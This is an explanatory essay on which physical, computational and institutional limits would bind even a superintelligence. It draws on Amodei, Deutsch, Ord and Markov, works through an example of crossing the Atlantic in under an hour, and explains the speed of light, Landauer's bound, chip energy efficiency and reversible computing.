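# Which physical, computational and institutional limits bind any intelligence, and how to tell

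## What counts as a limit that intelligence cannot remove

Intelligence, in a person or a machine, is the ability to solve problems by reasoning, planning, learning and inventing new methods. New methods have removed many obstacles that once looked permanent, so it is hard to say what a superintelligence (an AI system that far exceeds people at nearly every task) could do. Some people expect it to solve almost any scientific or engineering problem within days. Others expect it to wait, as everyone does now, for cells to grow, factories to open and regulators to decide. Much of this disagreement is about which obstacles would stop any mind, rather than only the minds that have tried so far.

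A message from Earth to Mars takes at least about three minutes, because the planets are about 55 million kilometres apart at their closest and no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300,000 kilometres a second. A far more intelligent sender could guess what people on Mars were going to ask and send the answer early, but it could not get fresh news to them any sooner.

Drug trials take years, but a better mind could shorten them by designing more effective drugs. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay on the good that advanced AI might do, Dario Amodei attributes much of the delay to drugs that barely work. If a cancer drug adds only a few months of life, researchers need a huge trial to detect the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. Trials of drugs with large effects go faster, and the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 were approved in nine months. A better mind could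 also deal with the paperwork overnight. It might still have to wait five years to see what a drug does to people over that time, unless it found a quicker measurement that predicted the result.

### Hard floors

A hard floor is the minimum time, energy, data, cost or error for a stated task that no increase in intelligence can reduce. Three minutes is a hard floor for getting news from Earth to Mars. Nobody has shown that testing a drug has a hard floor of several years, though it may well have a shorter one.

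To show that no intelligence could remove a limit, we need a reason that applies to every possible method, and a record of failure is not enough. David Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, compares two explanations of why a perpetual motion machine will not run. One is that a certain axle exerts too little torque on the wheel, and the other is that the machine would violate a conservation law. Both are true, but an inventor who knew only about the axle might waste years building better axles. The conservation law rules out every design, including those nobody has thought of yet, because it doesn't depend on how the machine works or who built it.

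A floor under time or cost is also a ceiling on achievement. A question to Mars and its reply take at least six minutes together, so an hour has room for at most ten exchanges in which each question depends on the last answer. Deutsch gives an example with energy. Suppose someone wants to turn a mass *m* of hydrogen into a larger mass *M* of gold, using an amount of energy *E*. Mass and energy are equivalent, so relativity makes the task impossible whenever

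*E* < (*M* − *m*)*c*²,

where *c* is the speed of light. As a floor, this means that every kilogram of gold beyond the mass of the hydrogen costs at least 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, or about 25 terawatt-hours. As a ceiling, it means that nobody with a given supply can make more gold than *m* + *E*/*c*². Deutsch adds that presumably no real device could come close to this. A floor that follows from one law may therefore lie far below the true least cost, and a plan can fail long before it reaches the floor that someone has proved.

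### Marginal returns to intelligence

For most obstacles, nobody can identify a hard limit, so it is more useful to ask how much extra intelligence would help. Economists ask how much extra labour, land or capital would help. Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist, proposes treating intelligence the same way. In his example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. The marginal returns to intelligence are how much more gets done when intelligence rises and everything else stays constant.

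A hypothetical project needs twelve months of thinking and twenty-four months of waiting for results. Doubling the speed of thought saves six months, doubling it again saves three, and a third doubling saves six weeks. However fast the thinking becomes, the project still takes at least two years unless someone shortens the waiting.

In other cases the returns to intelligence look high. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the immune system of bacteria, but it took them another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes. Amodei takes this as a sign that scientists were missing an idea, which cleverer ones might have had years earlier. On this and similar evidence, Amodei guesses that powerful AI could speed up major biological discoveries at least tenfold, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. Amodei is even open to a thousand years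 of progress in that time, but doubts that a hundred years could fit into one. Many experiments can run side by side, but each takes time, and some have to wait for the results of others. These estimates are one informed person's guesses, and Amodei presents them that way.

Amodei then lists five factors that could hold things up once intelligence is plentiful:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and machines run at their own pace, and so does anything that involves communicating with people.
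- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements from accelerators to choose between them. Being much cleverer might not help them, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power lets a forecaster see only a little further ahead.
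- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments slow many things down. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has reduced the impact of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei regards only the physical laws as absolute. The other factors may bind tightly at first and loosen later, as intelligence "routes around" them. It might develop laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals, build a bigger accelerator, or help to reform clinical trials. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader asked how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks have no way round them. This is a good objection to any firm minimum number of years. It is a weaker objection to the list itself, because being unable to rule out a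 shortcut is not the same as having found one.

### Three lists of limits

Two more recent lists cover some of the same ground. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, set out six limits that would bind even a superintelligence:

- Fundamental physics, which caps the speed of signals and of computation, the amount of information that a finite space can hold, and the energy efficiency of erasing information.
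- Real time. An experiment runs at the speed of the world unless someone can simulate it precisely enough, and large simulations take time too.
- Physical manipulation. Some arrangements of matter are logically possible but cannot exist in a finite space or with finite energy. The rest still take time, energy and materials to build.
- Ignorance, observability and controllability. Knowledge is incomplete and measurements have finite precision, which restricts what anyone can predict or control.
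- Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a computation needs.
- Logic. Some questions have no answer that any proof or program can reach.

Limits from complexity theory need the most care. Genewein and colleagues point out that these limits often apply to the hardest input of a given size (the worst case), and that approximate methods often do far better in practice. Some are also conjectures, which can turn out to be false. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of one of them, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve certain logic problems must grow exponentially with their size.

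The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, had a different question in mind. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones again. Ord asked what could bring this to a stop, and listed six kinds of ceiling. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would have to do experiments to gain knowledge, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and might find chaotic systems or other agents impossible to predict. Another ceiling is how much intelligence a given stock of resources can support. Progress could also stop lower down, at the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do, or the point where the training data lacks the information needed for some skill. Or the process might stall even earlier, because of some weakness in the AI that started it. (Ord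 also expects a minimum time for each round of improvement, which would limit the speed of the process rather than its height.)

| Kind of limit | Amodei | Genewein and colleagues | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical law | Physical laws | Fundamental physics | Part of the ceiling set by resources |
| Time for experiments and building | Speed of the outside world | Real time; physical manipulation | Need for experiments |
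| Missing information | Need for data | Ignorance and observability | Need for experiments; training data |
| Unpredictable systems | Intrinsic complexity | Limits on prediction and control | Chaotic systems and other agents |
| Hard or unsolvable computations | Not listed | Complexity theory; logic | Not listed |
| Opponents | Not listed | Not listed | Games stacked against the player |
| Laws, habits and governments | Constraints from humans | Not listed | Not listed |
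| Weaknesses of a particular AI design | Not listed | Not listed | Chips, algorithms, training data, early stalls |

The three lists agree on physical law, on the need to learn from the world by observation and experiment, and on the difficulty of predicting some systems. They differ largely because they answer different questions. Amodei wanted to know how fast AI could improve human lives, so he had to include institutions. Genewein and colleagues wanted to know what is technically feasible, and explicitly leave legal and regulatory constraints aside. Ord's lower ceilings mark where one process of improvement might level off. An intelligence explosion could get stuck at one of them, but they are not hard limits, since a cleverer designer might replace silicon chips or neural networks with something better.

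None of the lists shows whether a particular feat is possible. Genewein and colleagues say their own table does not easily settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. Someone has to work out which of the limits applies to each task and how much room it leaves.

### How much room the limits leave

People who accept the same physics disagree widely about which limits intelligence cannot remove. Deutsch holds that anything the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge. He argues that if the laws permitted a change that nobody could ever bring about, whatever they learned, that permanent failure would be a regularity in nature, and a statement of it would be a law of nature. The laws would then forbid the change, which contradicts the assumption that they permitted it.

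The conclusion is easy to overread, because "achievable" does not specify when something will be achieved or what resources it will take. *Travelling at the speed of light* (in/congruent, 2023) quotes a passage from Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* that applies the claim to any transformation "in a given time with given resources". Preventing Alzheimer's disease within five years, starting from today's laboratories, is therefore either forbidden or achievable, but we cannot tell which from Deutsch's argument.

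Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, think that machines could come close to the physical limits and that human brains are nowhere near them. The online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses speed of thought as an example. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if matching one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. They add that much smaller advantages have often let some groups of people dominate others.

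The speed argument is strong about thinking, but faster thinking does not speed up the rest of the world. To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, the three-minute signal delay to Mars would be as long as three weeks are to a person, and a two-year drug trial would be as long as 20,000 years. Such a mind would have good reason to look for ways to avoid waiting, but it would spend nearly all of its time waiting when it found none.

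Others think the outside world sets the pace. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", expect slow change, largely because of institutions. Kevin Kelly, on the blog The Technium, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". Kelly argues that no mind could work out how the body ages by reading everything already published, or go from past experiments to working nuclear fusion in a day. This argument works well against a mind that can only read, but it is weaker against the AI that Amodei has in mind, which would run experiments, direct laboratories and invent new instruments. That AI would still have to wait for its experiments, but it might need far fewer of them.

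Whether a limit exists is also a separate question from how far away it is. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that there are real limits to prediction, but notes that this does not mean people are anywhere near them. We can know that a limit exists without knowing whether a forecaster could still improve a great deal or hardly at all before reaching it.

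### Present resources and acquired resources

Arguments about limits often fail to distinguish what an intelligence can do with its current resources from what it can do after using its intelligence to get more. Amodei's example of particle physicists shows the difference. With today's measurements, a superintelligent physicist might be no better than anyone else at telling which theory is true, but with a bigger accelerator it might settle the matter quickly. Someone who says superintelligence would not help and someone who says it would build the accelerator can both be right, because they are answering different questions.

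Other writers make similar distinctions. Deutsch defines wealth as the set of changes that someone could bring about without creating new knowledge. He also distinguishes a task from its "pharaonic" version, which includes obtaining everything needed to carry it out and is named after the Biblical pharaoh who made the Israelite slaves find their own materials for bricks. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom separates the "direct reach" of an intelligence from its "indirect reach". A mind that is merely very fast and one that is better in quality differ in direct reach because they are good at different tasks, but they have the same indirect reach because each could eventually create the other.

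Getting more resources takes time, which is easy to forget when someone says that a superintelligence would get round a problem. The accelerator needs a site, magnets and money before it produces any data, so a shortage of data becomes a construction project with its own minimum duration. Any claim with a deadline has to include that time. "No AI could settle this question with existing measurements" and "no AI could settle this question within twenty years" therefore need separate evidence. The second is much harder to support because it has to cover every instrument that anyone could build in those twenty years.

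Acquiring more resources sometimes runs into a physical limit too. Ord points out that the solar system has one star out of the 200 billion in the galaxy, and that growth beyond it would be slow and "cubic". Nothing can spread faster than light, so the region within reach is at best a sphere whose radius grows in proportion to time. Its volume, and roughly the number of stars in it, grows with the cube of time. Doubling the time gives eight times as many stars, but a process that keeps doubling at regular intervals will eventually outgrow any cube. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light-years away, so expansion adds no stars at all in the first four years.

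## Six questions to ask of any claimed limit

Judging a claim such as "no AI could do this in under ten years" requires breaking it into parts, and the six questions below are one way to do that. They are a synthesis rather than an established method, and they draw most heavily on *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014), a review of what stops computers from getting faster.

1. What exactly is the task, and what counts as success?
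2. Which quantity has a limit, and how large is that limit?
3. What supports it: a physical law, a theorem, a conjecture, a past trend or a rule?
4. Do its assumptions hold in this case, or does it concern only worst cases, exact answers or isolated systems?
5. How far is present practice from the limit?
6. Is there another route to the same goal, and who could change the limit, at what price?

A claimed limit can't be tested without answers to the first two questions. "AI will never predict the stock market" could mean that no program will ever beat the market average, which is false because some programs beat it on some days, or that no program will ever foresee every price, which nobody disputes. Evidence could support or refute a claim that names the market, the period and the size of the error.

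### What supports a limit

Suppose the only way to compare the heights of 100 people is to stand two of them back to back. Finding the tallest then takes at least 99 comparisons, because 99 people have to be ruled out and each comparison rules out only one.

This is a small impossibility proof, and it works the same way as the famous ones. It holds however the comparisons are organised, so it covers knockout tournaments, random pairings and any scheme a superintelligence might invent. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of such theorems, describes them as proofs by contradiction, which assume that a successful method exists and show that this assumption conflicts with itself or with something already known. The survey adds that these results are useful even when nobody knows the final solution, because researchers learn where not to look.

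An impossibility proof establishes that every method fails, while a record of failure establishes only that the methods people have tried failed. However many have failed, the next might work, and experts who relied on such records have been wrong before. A long record is still evidence that a problem is hard, especially if many skilled people tried very different approaches. But the record also depends on who tried, so it is a weaker guide for a mind that would try other things.

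Some proofs fall between the two, because they rule out a family of methods but not every method. One example concerns the P versus NP question, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Markov describes how researchers proved that certain categories of technique could not show that the answer is no. These results helped them quickly dismiss an attempted proof by Vinay Deolalikar in August 2010, but they don't rule out a proof by some other technique.

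Physical laws also apply to every method, but they rest on experiment rather than proof. A bound that rests on a conjecture, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, covers every method if the conjecture is true, but loses its support if the conjecture is false.

Past trends are weaker support, because neither decades of steady progress nor a stall shows whether a limit exists. Chip engineers once expected processors to reach 10 gigahertz by the time chips had 45-nanometre features, but Markov reports that they stayed at 3 to 4 gigahertz, largely because faster chips were too hard to cool. A 2004 roadmap that forecast machines with 50 quantum bits by 2012 was also too optimistic. Markov says such forecasts failed because forecasters assumed solutions long before anyone had developed them and overlooked important limits.

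### Whether the limit applies, and how far away it is

The proof about the 100 people assumes that they can be compared only in pairs. Someone who lowers a horizontal bar from the ceiling until it touches a head finds the tallest person without comparing any pairs. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to the task.

Much the same thing happened in chip-making. Manufacturers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask, and diffraction blurs the image. According to a standard formula, the smallest spot that a lens can form has a diameter of

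*d* = *λ*/NA,

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light and NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. With the best optics NA is about 1.4, and the smallest feature is about half of *d*, or *λ*/2.8. For lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometres this comes to about 69 nanometres. Yet Markov notes that manufacturers used these lasers for the 45-nanometre generation of chips, and later for the 22- and 14-nanometre generations. They lit the masks from an angle, and they gave up the idea that a mask should look like the circuit. Engineers calculated how the light would blur and shifted the edges of the mask to compensate. Nobody repealed the physics of diffraction. What failed was the step from "light blurs" to "chips cannot have smaller features".

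Many physical limits are stated for isolated systems, but few real tasks involve one. The total entropy, or disorder, of an isolated system never falls. A refrigerator can reduce the entropy of the food inside it because it isn't isolated; it draws power and releases heat into the kitchen.

Even when a limit applies, it may be too far away to matter. Markov calls such limits "loose", and calls a limit "tight" if practice can come close to it. Two calculations from basic physics allowed Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to continue for another 150 and 600 years. In 2014 the industry's roadmap predicted 10 to 20 more years, for reasons of technology and cost. The physical limits would have been almost no help in planning a chip factory. Markov found that reasonably tight limits are rare, and advised engineers who run into one to study its assumptions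 to find a way round it.

### Four classes of limit

The answers sort limits into four classes:

- A **fixed limit** follows from a well-tested physical law, or from a proved theorem whose assumptions the task meets.
- A **conditional limit** holds only if an unproved conjecture is true.
- A **resource limit** moves when someone supplies more energy, instruments, samples, machines or money.
- A **decision limit** exists because people or institutions require it, and they could change it.

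The answer to the third question usually determines a limit's class, but the answer to the fourth can change it. A theorem does not set a fixed limit if its assumptions don't hold. Some obstacles belong to none of the classes. If nobody knows how to do something, but no law, conjecture, shortage or rule stands in the way, it is an unsolved problem, and more intelligence may be enough to solve it.

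Most real obstacles combine more than one kind of limit, as the American ban on civil supersonic flight over land shows. An aircraft that flies faster than sound creates shock waves that merge into a sonic boom, and no regulator can change that. In 1973 engineers had not solved the problem of monitoring and controlling booms well enough to protect people on the ground. In response, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided to forbid civil aircraft to exceed the speed of sound over the United States without special permission.

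The ban on supersonic flight over land outlasted the problem that prompted it. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the ban was aimed at the sonic boom rather than at speed, and that pilots can now fly faster than sound in ways that keep the boom from reaching the ground. The agency therefore proposes to replace the ban with a limit on the boom, which could add no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot to the pressure at the surface, about one twenty-thousandth of normal air pressure. Unlike a law of physics, the ban could be changed, but it was more than bureaucracy because it addressed a real noise problem.

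When a claimed limit has several causes, it is best to separate them before classifying it, because they respond to different things. A ten-year project might consist of two years of unavoidable waiting, then five years in a queue for scarce equipment, then three years of reviews. If we call the whole delay fixed, we overstate the minimum by eight years. Calling it all red tape wrongly implies that officials could remove the seven years of waiting and queueing.

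### Crossing the Atlantic in under an hour

"No one can cross the Atlantic in under an hour" sounds like a claim about physics. If flying over the ocean counts as crossing it, the claim has been false since 1961, when Yuri Gagarin passed over the South Atlantic while orbiting the Earth. The claim is harder to refute if crossing means carrying a living person from the ground in New York to the ground in London, about 5,570 kilometres away, timed from take-off to touchdown.

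This definition still leaves out much of the journey. SpaceX has proposed carrying passengers between the two cities by rocket in under 30 minutes, but NASASpaceflight (2025) points out that this excludes boarding and getting off. Fortune (2017) noted that passengers could easily spend longer than that in the immigration queue. A claim about an hour from door to door would be much easier to defend.

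The claimed limit is a minimum time of 60 minutes, which means an average speed of about 1.5 kilometres a second, or five times the speed of sound. The speed of light does not set this limit, since light covers the distance in 19 thousandths of a second.

Orbital speed comes closer to being a limit. At about 7.8 kilometres a second, a coasting vehicle falls towards the Earth exactly as fast as the surface curves away beneath it. The crossing would take 12 minutes at that speed. A faster vehicle would have to keep pushing itself downwards to avoid flying off into space, which would take a great deal of fuel. The crossing doesn't require orbital speed, though. Ignoring the air, a capsule on the lowest-energy arc would leave at about 6 kilometres a second and land about 22 minutes later.

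The next worry is whether passengers could stand the acceleration. Suppose the vehicle speeds up at a steady rate *a* for half the distance *d*, and slows down at the same rate for the other half. The journey then takes

*t* = 2√(*d*/*a*).

If *a* equals the acceleration of gravity at the Earth's surface (1 g), the crossing takes 25 minutes. If it took an hour, passengers would feel less than a fifth of 1 g from the acceleration. Space shuttle astronauts experienced about 3 g during launch. The acceleration a passenger can tolerate does set a minimum crossing time, but for a healthy passenger it is well below an hour.

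Heating is a harder problem. At 6 kilometres a second, each kilogram of the vehicle has 18 megajoules of kinetic energy, enough to boil away nearly seven kilograms of water, and the vehicle must lose almost all of it before it stops. The laws of physics fix that amount, but the vehicle's design determines how much of the heat reaches the passengers. A blunt shape leaves most of the heat in the surrounding air, and a heat shield keeps much of the rest away from the passengers. Crews have returned from orbit this way, at higher speeds, since the 1960s.

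Present practice depends on which vehicles we count. An airliner takes about seven hours and 20 minutes from New York to Paris, according to Inverse's *SpaceX Starship*, and Maharishi (2026), in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, writes that supersonic jets could reach London in three hours. NASA planned a much faster emergency crossing for the space shuttle. If an engine failed between two and a half and seven and a half minutes after launch from Florida, the crew could fly on to an air base in Spain or France. NASA's *Space Shuttle Transoceanic Abort Landing (TAL) Sites* estimates that they would land 25 to 30 minutes after deciding to divert, which is at most 38 minutes after lift-off. *Transatlantic Landing Abort*, part of an older reference text on the shuttle, gives about 45 minutes. No crew ever had to try it, so these times come from a carefully prepared plan, not a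 demonstration.

Rockets that might do this for paying passengers are at an early stage. Spaceflight Now's *Starship returns to Earth* (2026) reported that SpaceX's Starship first flew to orbit on September 28, 2026, after thirteen suborbital tests. In November, SpaceX caught a Starship returning to the Texas base it had left the day before, according to Barker and Rains (2026), in *SpaceX completes historic 'catch' at Texas base after Starship returns to Earth*. Starship has not yet carried passengers across an ocean.

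Nobody sold tickets because NASA's plan required so much time, labor and transport. Before a launch, a team spent four or five days preparing each landing site. After an emergency landing, the crew would have needed about 30 minutes to power down the shuttle before getting out. NASA expected to need 450 people and about 19 flights by large cargo aircraft to prepare the shuttle for its return.

Airspace rules add a requirement for permission, but they do not set a one-hour minimum. American rules already allow aircraft to fly faster than sound offshore if no sonic boom reaches the United States. The FAA can also make exceptions over land, and its *Petition for Authorization To Exceed Mach 1* (2026) records that it granted one to the aircraft company Hermeus in April. A regulator could block a passenger rocket service altogether and later allow it to start.

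A traveller who only wants to talk to someone in London can make a video call instead, and the signal crosses the ocean in a small fraction of a second. A call doesn't help if the traveller is carrying a kidney for a transplant.

| Obstacle | What it means for New York to London | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | At least 0.019 seconds | Fixed |
| Orbital speed | About 12 minutes for a vehicle coasting at low altitude | Fixed for coasting; resource if fuel is available to go faster |
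| Heating | A set amount of energy to lose, but no minimum of an hour | Fixed amount of energy; resource limit on shielding |
| Acceleration | About 25 minutes at a steady 1 g | Part resource (seats and suits), part decision (how much risk and discomfort to accept) |
| Vehicles and landing sites | No passenger service today | Resource |
| Airspace rules | No flight without permission | Decision |

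None of these limits is conditional, because none depends on an unproved conjecture. Conditional limits are mostly found in computing. No fixed limit in the table comes near 60 minutes. The only part of the original claim that holds is that nobody sells such a journey in December 2026, and the reasons are rockets, money, safety and licences.

### Three common errors

The first error is to cite a theorem whose assumptions fail. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. This rules out a method that works in all cases, but people sometimes take it to mean that nobody can tell whether a given program will stop. Markov points out that software developers answer this question for particular programs when they review each other's code, as do teachers when they mark programming exams.

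*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, makes the same point about NP-hard problems, which are widely believed to have no method that solves every case quickly. A particular case may have some regularity that makes it easy, an approximate answer may be enough, or there may be a way to avoid the problem. The post's conclusion that computational complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do is too strong. Approximation does not always help. Markov gives the example of finding the largest group in a network whose members are all connected to each other, where an accurate approximation is as hard to find as the exact answer. The post itself says that some codes will probably resist even a superintelligence. Code-makers choose hard cases on purpose, so a codebreaker cannot count on getting an easy one.

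Another error is to mistake current practice for the limit. Someone who knew only airline timetables might put the minimum time for crossing the Atlantic at about seven hours, some twenty times as long as a coasting capsule would take on its arc. Likewise, someone who tried to design a computer processor by testing random arrangements of parts would face more than they could ever test, and might decide that the task was hopeless. The discussion below *10 quick takes about AGI* notes that people design processors anyway. The huge number of arrangements limits blind search, which is not how engineers work.

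Changing the task without saying so is also an error, and both sides of an argument make it. An optimist who offers a video call in place of a flight has replaced moving a person with moving information. A pessimist can make the task harder by requiring success at the first attempt. One participant in the same discussion had often seen people argue that even a superintelligence could not get some difficult thing right the first time. That may well be true, but it does not establish how many attempts the task would take. Unless someone has confined the system to a single attempt, it can make more, and it might need far fewer than people would.

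## Physical limits on speed, energy and storage

### The speed of light

The far side of the Earth is about 20,000 kilometres away along the surface, so a signal that goes round the planet takes at least 67 milliseconds to get there, even at the speed of light. In optical fibre, where light moves at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, it takes about 100. The minimum for a straight path through the planet is 43 milliseconds. Neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unimpeded, could take that path, but detectors catch so few of them that the link would carry data too slowly to be useful. A signal to Mars takes at least three minutes, and about 22 minutes when the planets are farthest apart.

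Light delay matters inside computers too. The clock in NVIDIA's H100 AI chip ticks 1.83 billion times a second, and Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, note that light travels only 16 centimetres between ticks. A signal sent along the Earth's surface to the far side and back takes at least 133 milliseconds, or about 240 million ticks. If every step of a calculation had to wait for such a round trip, the computer could complete only seven steps a second, however fast its chips were.

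No known method avoids this delay, but people can often manage with fewer messages. Streaming companies keep copies of films near their viewers, and a Mars rover with a capable AI on board rarely needs instructions from Earth. Copies don't help when two places have to agree about something that has just happened. If travellers in Madrid and Wellington, on opposite sides of the world, try to buy the last seat on a flight at the same moment, one of them must wait for a signal to cross the planet, or the airline risks selling the seat twice.

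Quantum entanglement can't be used to send messages faster than light. Measurements on two entangled particles agree in surprising ways at any distance, but neither experimenter can choose the result. In 1982 the physicist Nick Herbert published a design for a faster-than-light telegraph, meant to get round this by copying one of the particles many times. Other physicists then showed that an unknown quantum state can't be copied exactly, a result now known as the no-cloning theorem.

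A machine that copies quantum bits would turn a bit in state 0 into two bits, 00, and a bit in state 1 into 11. A quantum bit can also be in a superposition, a combination of both states. Because quantum mechanics is linear, the machine must turn a combination of 0 and 1 into the same combination of 00 and 11. But two independent copies would also contain 01 and 10, so no machine can copy every unknown quantum state perfectly. A machine can still make imperfect copies, and anyone who knows how to prepare a state can prepare it again. This limit does not affect ordinary files, including an AI's program.

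### The second law and the cost of erasing a bit

Energy is conserved, so no machine can put out more energy than it takes in. The second law of thermodynamics, which says that the entropy of an isolated system never falls, also rules out many machines that conserve energy. A ship that powered its propellers only by cooling the seawater around it would conserve energy, but it is impossible because an engine needs somewhere colder to release heat. An engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*c/*T*h of the heat it receives into work, where *T*h and *T*c are the hot and cold temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 850 kelvin and cooling water at 300 kelvin, the limit is 65%.

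In the nineteenth century James Clerk Maxwell imagined a way to violate the second law of thermodynamics by intelligence alone. A tiny being, known as Maxwell's demon, guards a door between two boxes of gas. It lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, making one box hot and the other cold without doing any work. The demon needs only to know which molecules are fast, but it must record what it learns. Its memory eventually fills up, and clearing it creates at least as much entropy as the sorting removed.

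Rolf Landauer worked out the price in 1961. Erasing one bit at temperature *T* releases at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), explains the reason. At the smallest scale the laws of physics never merge two different histories into one, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. If it went into another part of the computer, the machine has only moved it. If it went into the random motion of molecules, their entropy has risen by at least *k* ln 2, and that is heat.

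The same amount, *kT* ln 2 per bit, is the most work that anyone, however intelligent, can extract from a gas by using information about it. A terabyte of perfectly accurate information about the molecules in a room would therefore yield at most about 23 billionths of a joule.

Landauer's bound applies only to operations that lose information. Lloyd recounts that the computing pioneer John von Neumann had wrongly guessed in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate *kT* ln 2 of energy.

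### How far a current chip is from the bound

NVIDIA rates Blackwell Ultra, its leading AI chip of 2025, at 15 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 4-bit numbers, with a maximum power of 1,400 watts. Dividing the power by the speed gives 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation. For a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of the newer Rubin chips, NVIDIA lists 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second, which works out to a similar figure of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation. These are peak ratings, and real programs perform fewer operations per joule.

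To compare this with Landauer's bound, we have to assume how many bits one operation erases. Ho and colleagues estimate that an efficient chip must switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. If each switch erases one bit, 300 erasures per operation is a middling assumption.

| Energy per 4-bit operation | Joules | Blackwell Ultra uses |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra at peak rating | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | – |
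| Estimated best for conventional silicon | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 440 times as much |
| Landauer's bound, 3,000 erasures | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 11,000 times as much |
| Landauer's bound, 300 erasures | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 110,000 times as much |
| Landauer's bound, 30 erasures | 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.1 million times as much |
| Landauer's bound, 1 erasure | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 33 million times as much |

The size of this gap depends on what is counted. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) counts only 12 erased bits for each token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model produces, and finds a gap of about 10¹⁹. That count is a reasonable floor for producing a token by any method, but the resulting gap is a poor guide to how much chips could improve while still erasing the results of all the multiplications used to produce the token.

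The second row of the table is an engineering limit from Ho and colleagues, who asked how efficient CMOS, the standard silicon technology, could become if it kept discarding the energy used in every switching operation. A transistor that must hold its state reliably needs ten to a hundred times more energy than Landauer's minimum. The wires use even more, because a chip has to charge them each time it moves a bit, and the charge needed for a given length of wire at a given voltage has hardly changed in over a decade. Lower voltages would help, but below about 0.1 volts errors would probably cancel the savings. Most of the heat of erasing a bit in silicon memory also comes from capacitors, which store the bit and must be discharged to erase it, according to *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026).

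Ho and colleagues say their estimate could be off by about a factor of five in either direction. The energy efficiency of AI chips has doubled roughly every 2.7 years. If that pace continued, chips would reach the silicon limit in about 24 years and Landauer's bound, assuming 300 erasures per operation, in about 45. A different kind of hardware could remove the silicon limit.

### Reversible computing and cooling

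Reversible computing could avoid Landauer's energy limit by never erasing information. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and returns one, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the output is 0, three different pairs of inputs could have produced it, so the gate has lost information. A reversible gate outputs its inputs along with the answer. This fills the computer's memory with intermediate results, but in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that they can be cleared by copying the final answer and then running the whole computation backwards until the rest of the memory returns to its starting state.

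Running a computation backwards takes time, and keeping its intermediate results takes memory. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, calculate the trade-off for a computation whose stages must happen in order. With room for eight saved states, a computer can complete 128 stages without erasing anything. Room for a ninth doubles that to 256 but nearly triples the number of operations. Reversible operations also waste some energy unless they run infinitely slowly. They find that with limited memory and a fixed clock speed, a long computation uses the least energy if it works reversibly for a stretch, erases one saved state, and repeats. If erasing uses less energy than a reversible step, the best plan is to erase everything immediately, as chips do now.

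A reversible operation wastes half as much energy if it takes twice as long, so *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for designing reversible circuits, says that they trade speed for energy "roughly one for one". Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the chip company Vaire, gave FirstPrinciples the example of a chip run at half speed. It performs half as many operations per second, each using half the energy, so it draws a quarter of the power. Two such chips do the work of the original with half the electricity, but the second chip adds to the hardware cost.

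So far the energy savings are modest. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reported in 2025 that Vaire's test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation. The circuits that recycle the energy also take up space. *ZettaLith* (2025), a design study for an AI accelerator, puts the diameter of one of Vaire's resonators at 34 micrometres. About 90,000 of the H100's transistors would fit in a circle that size.

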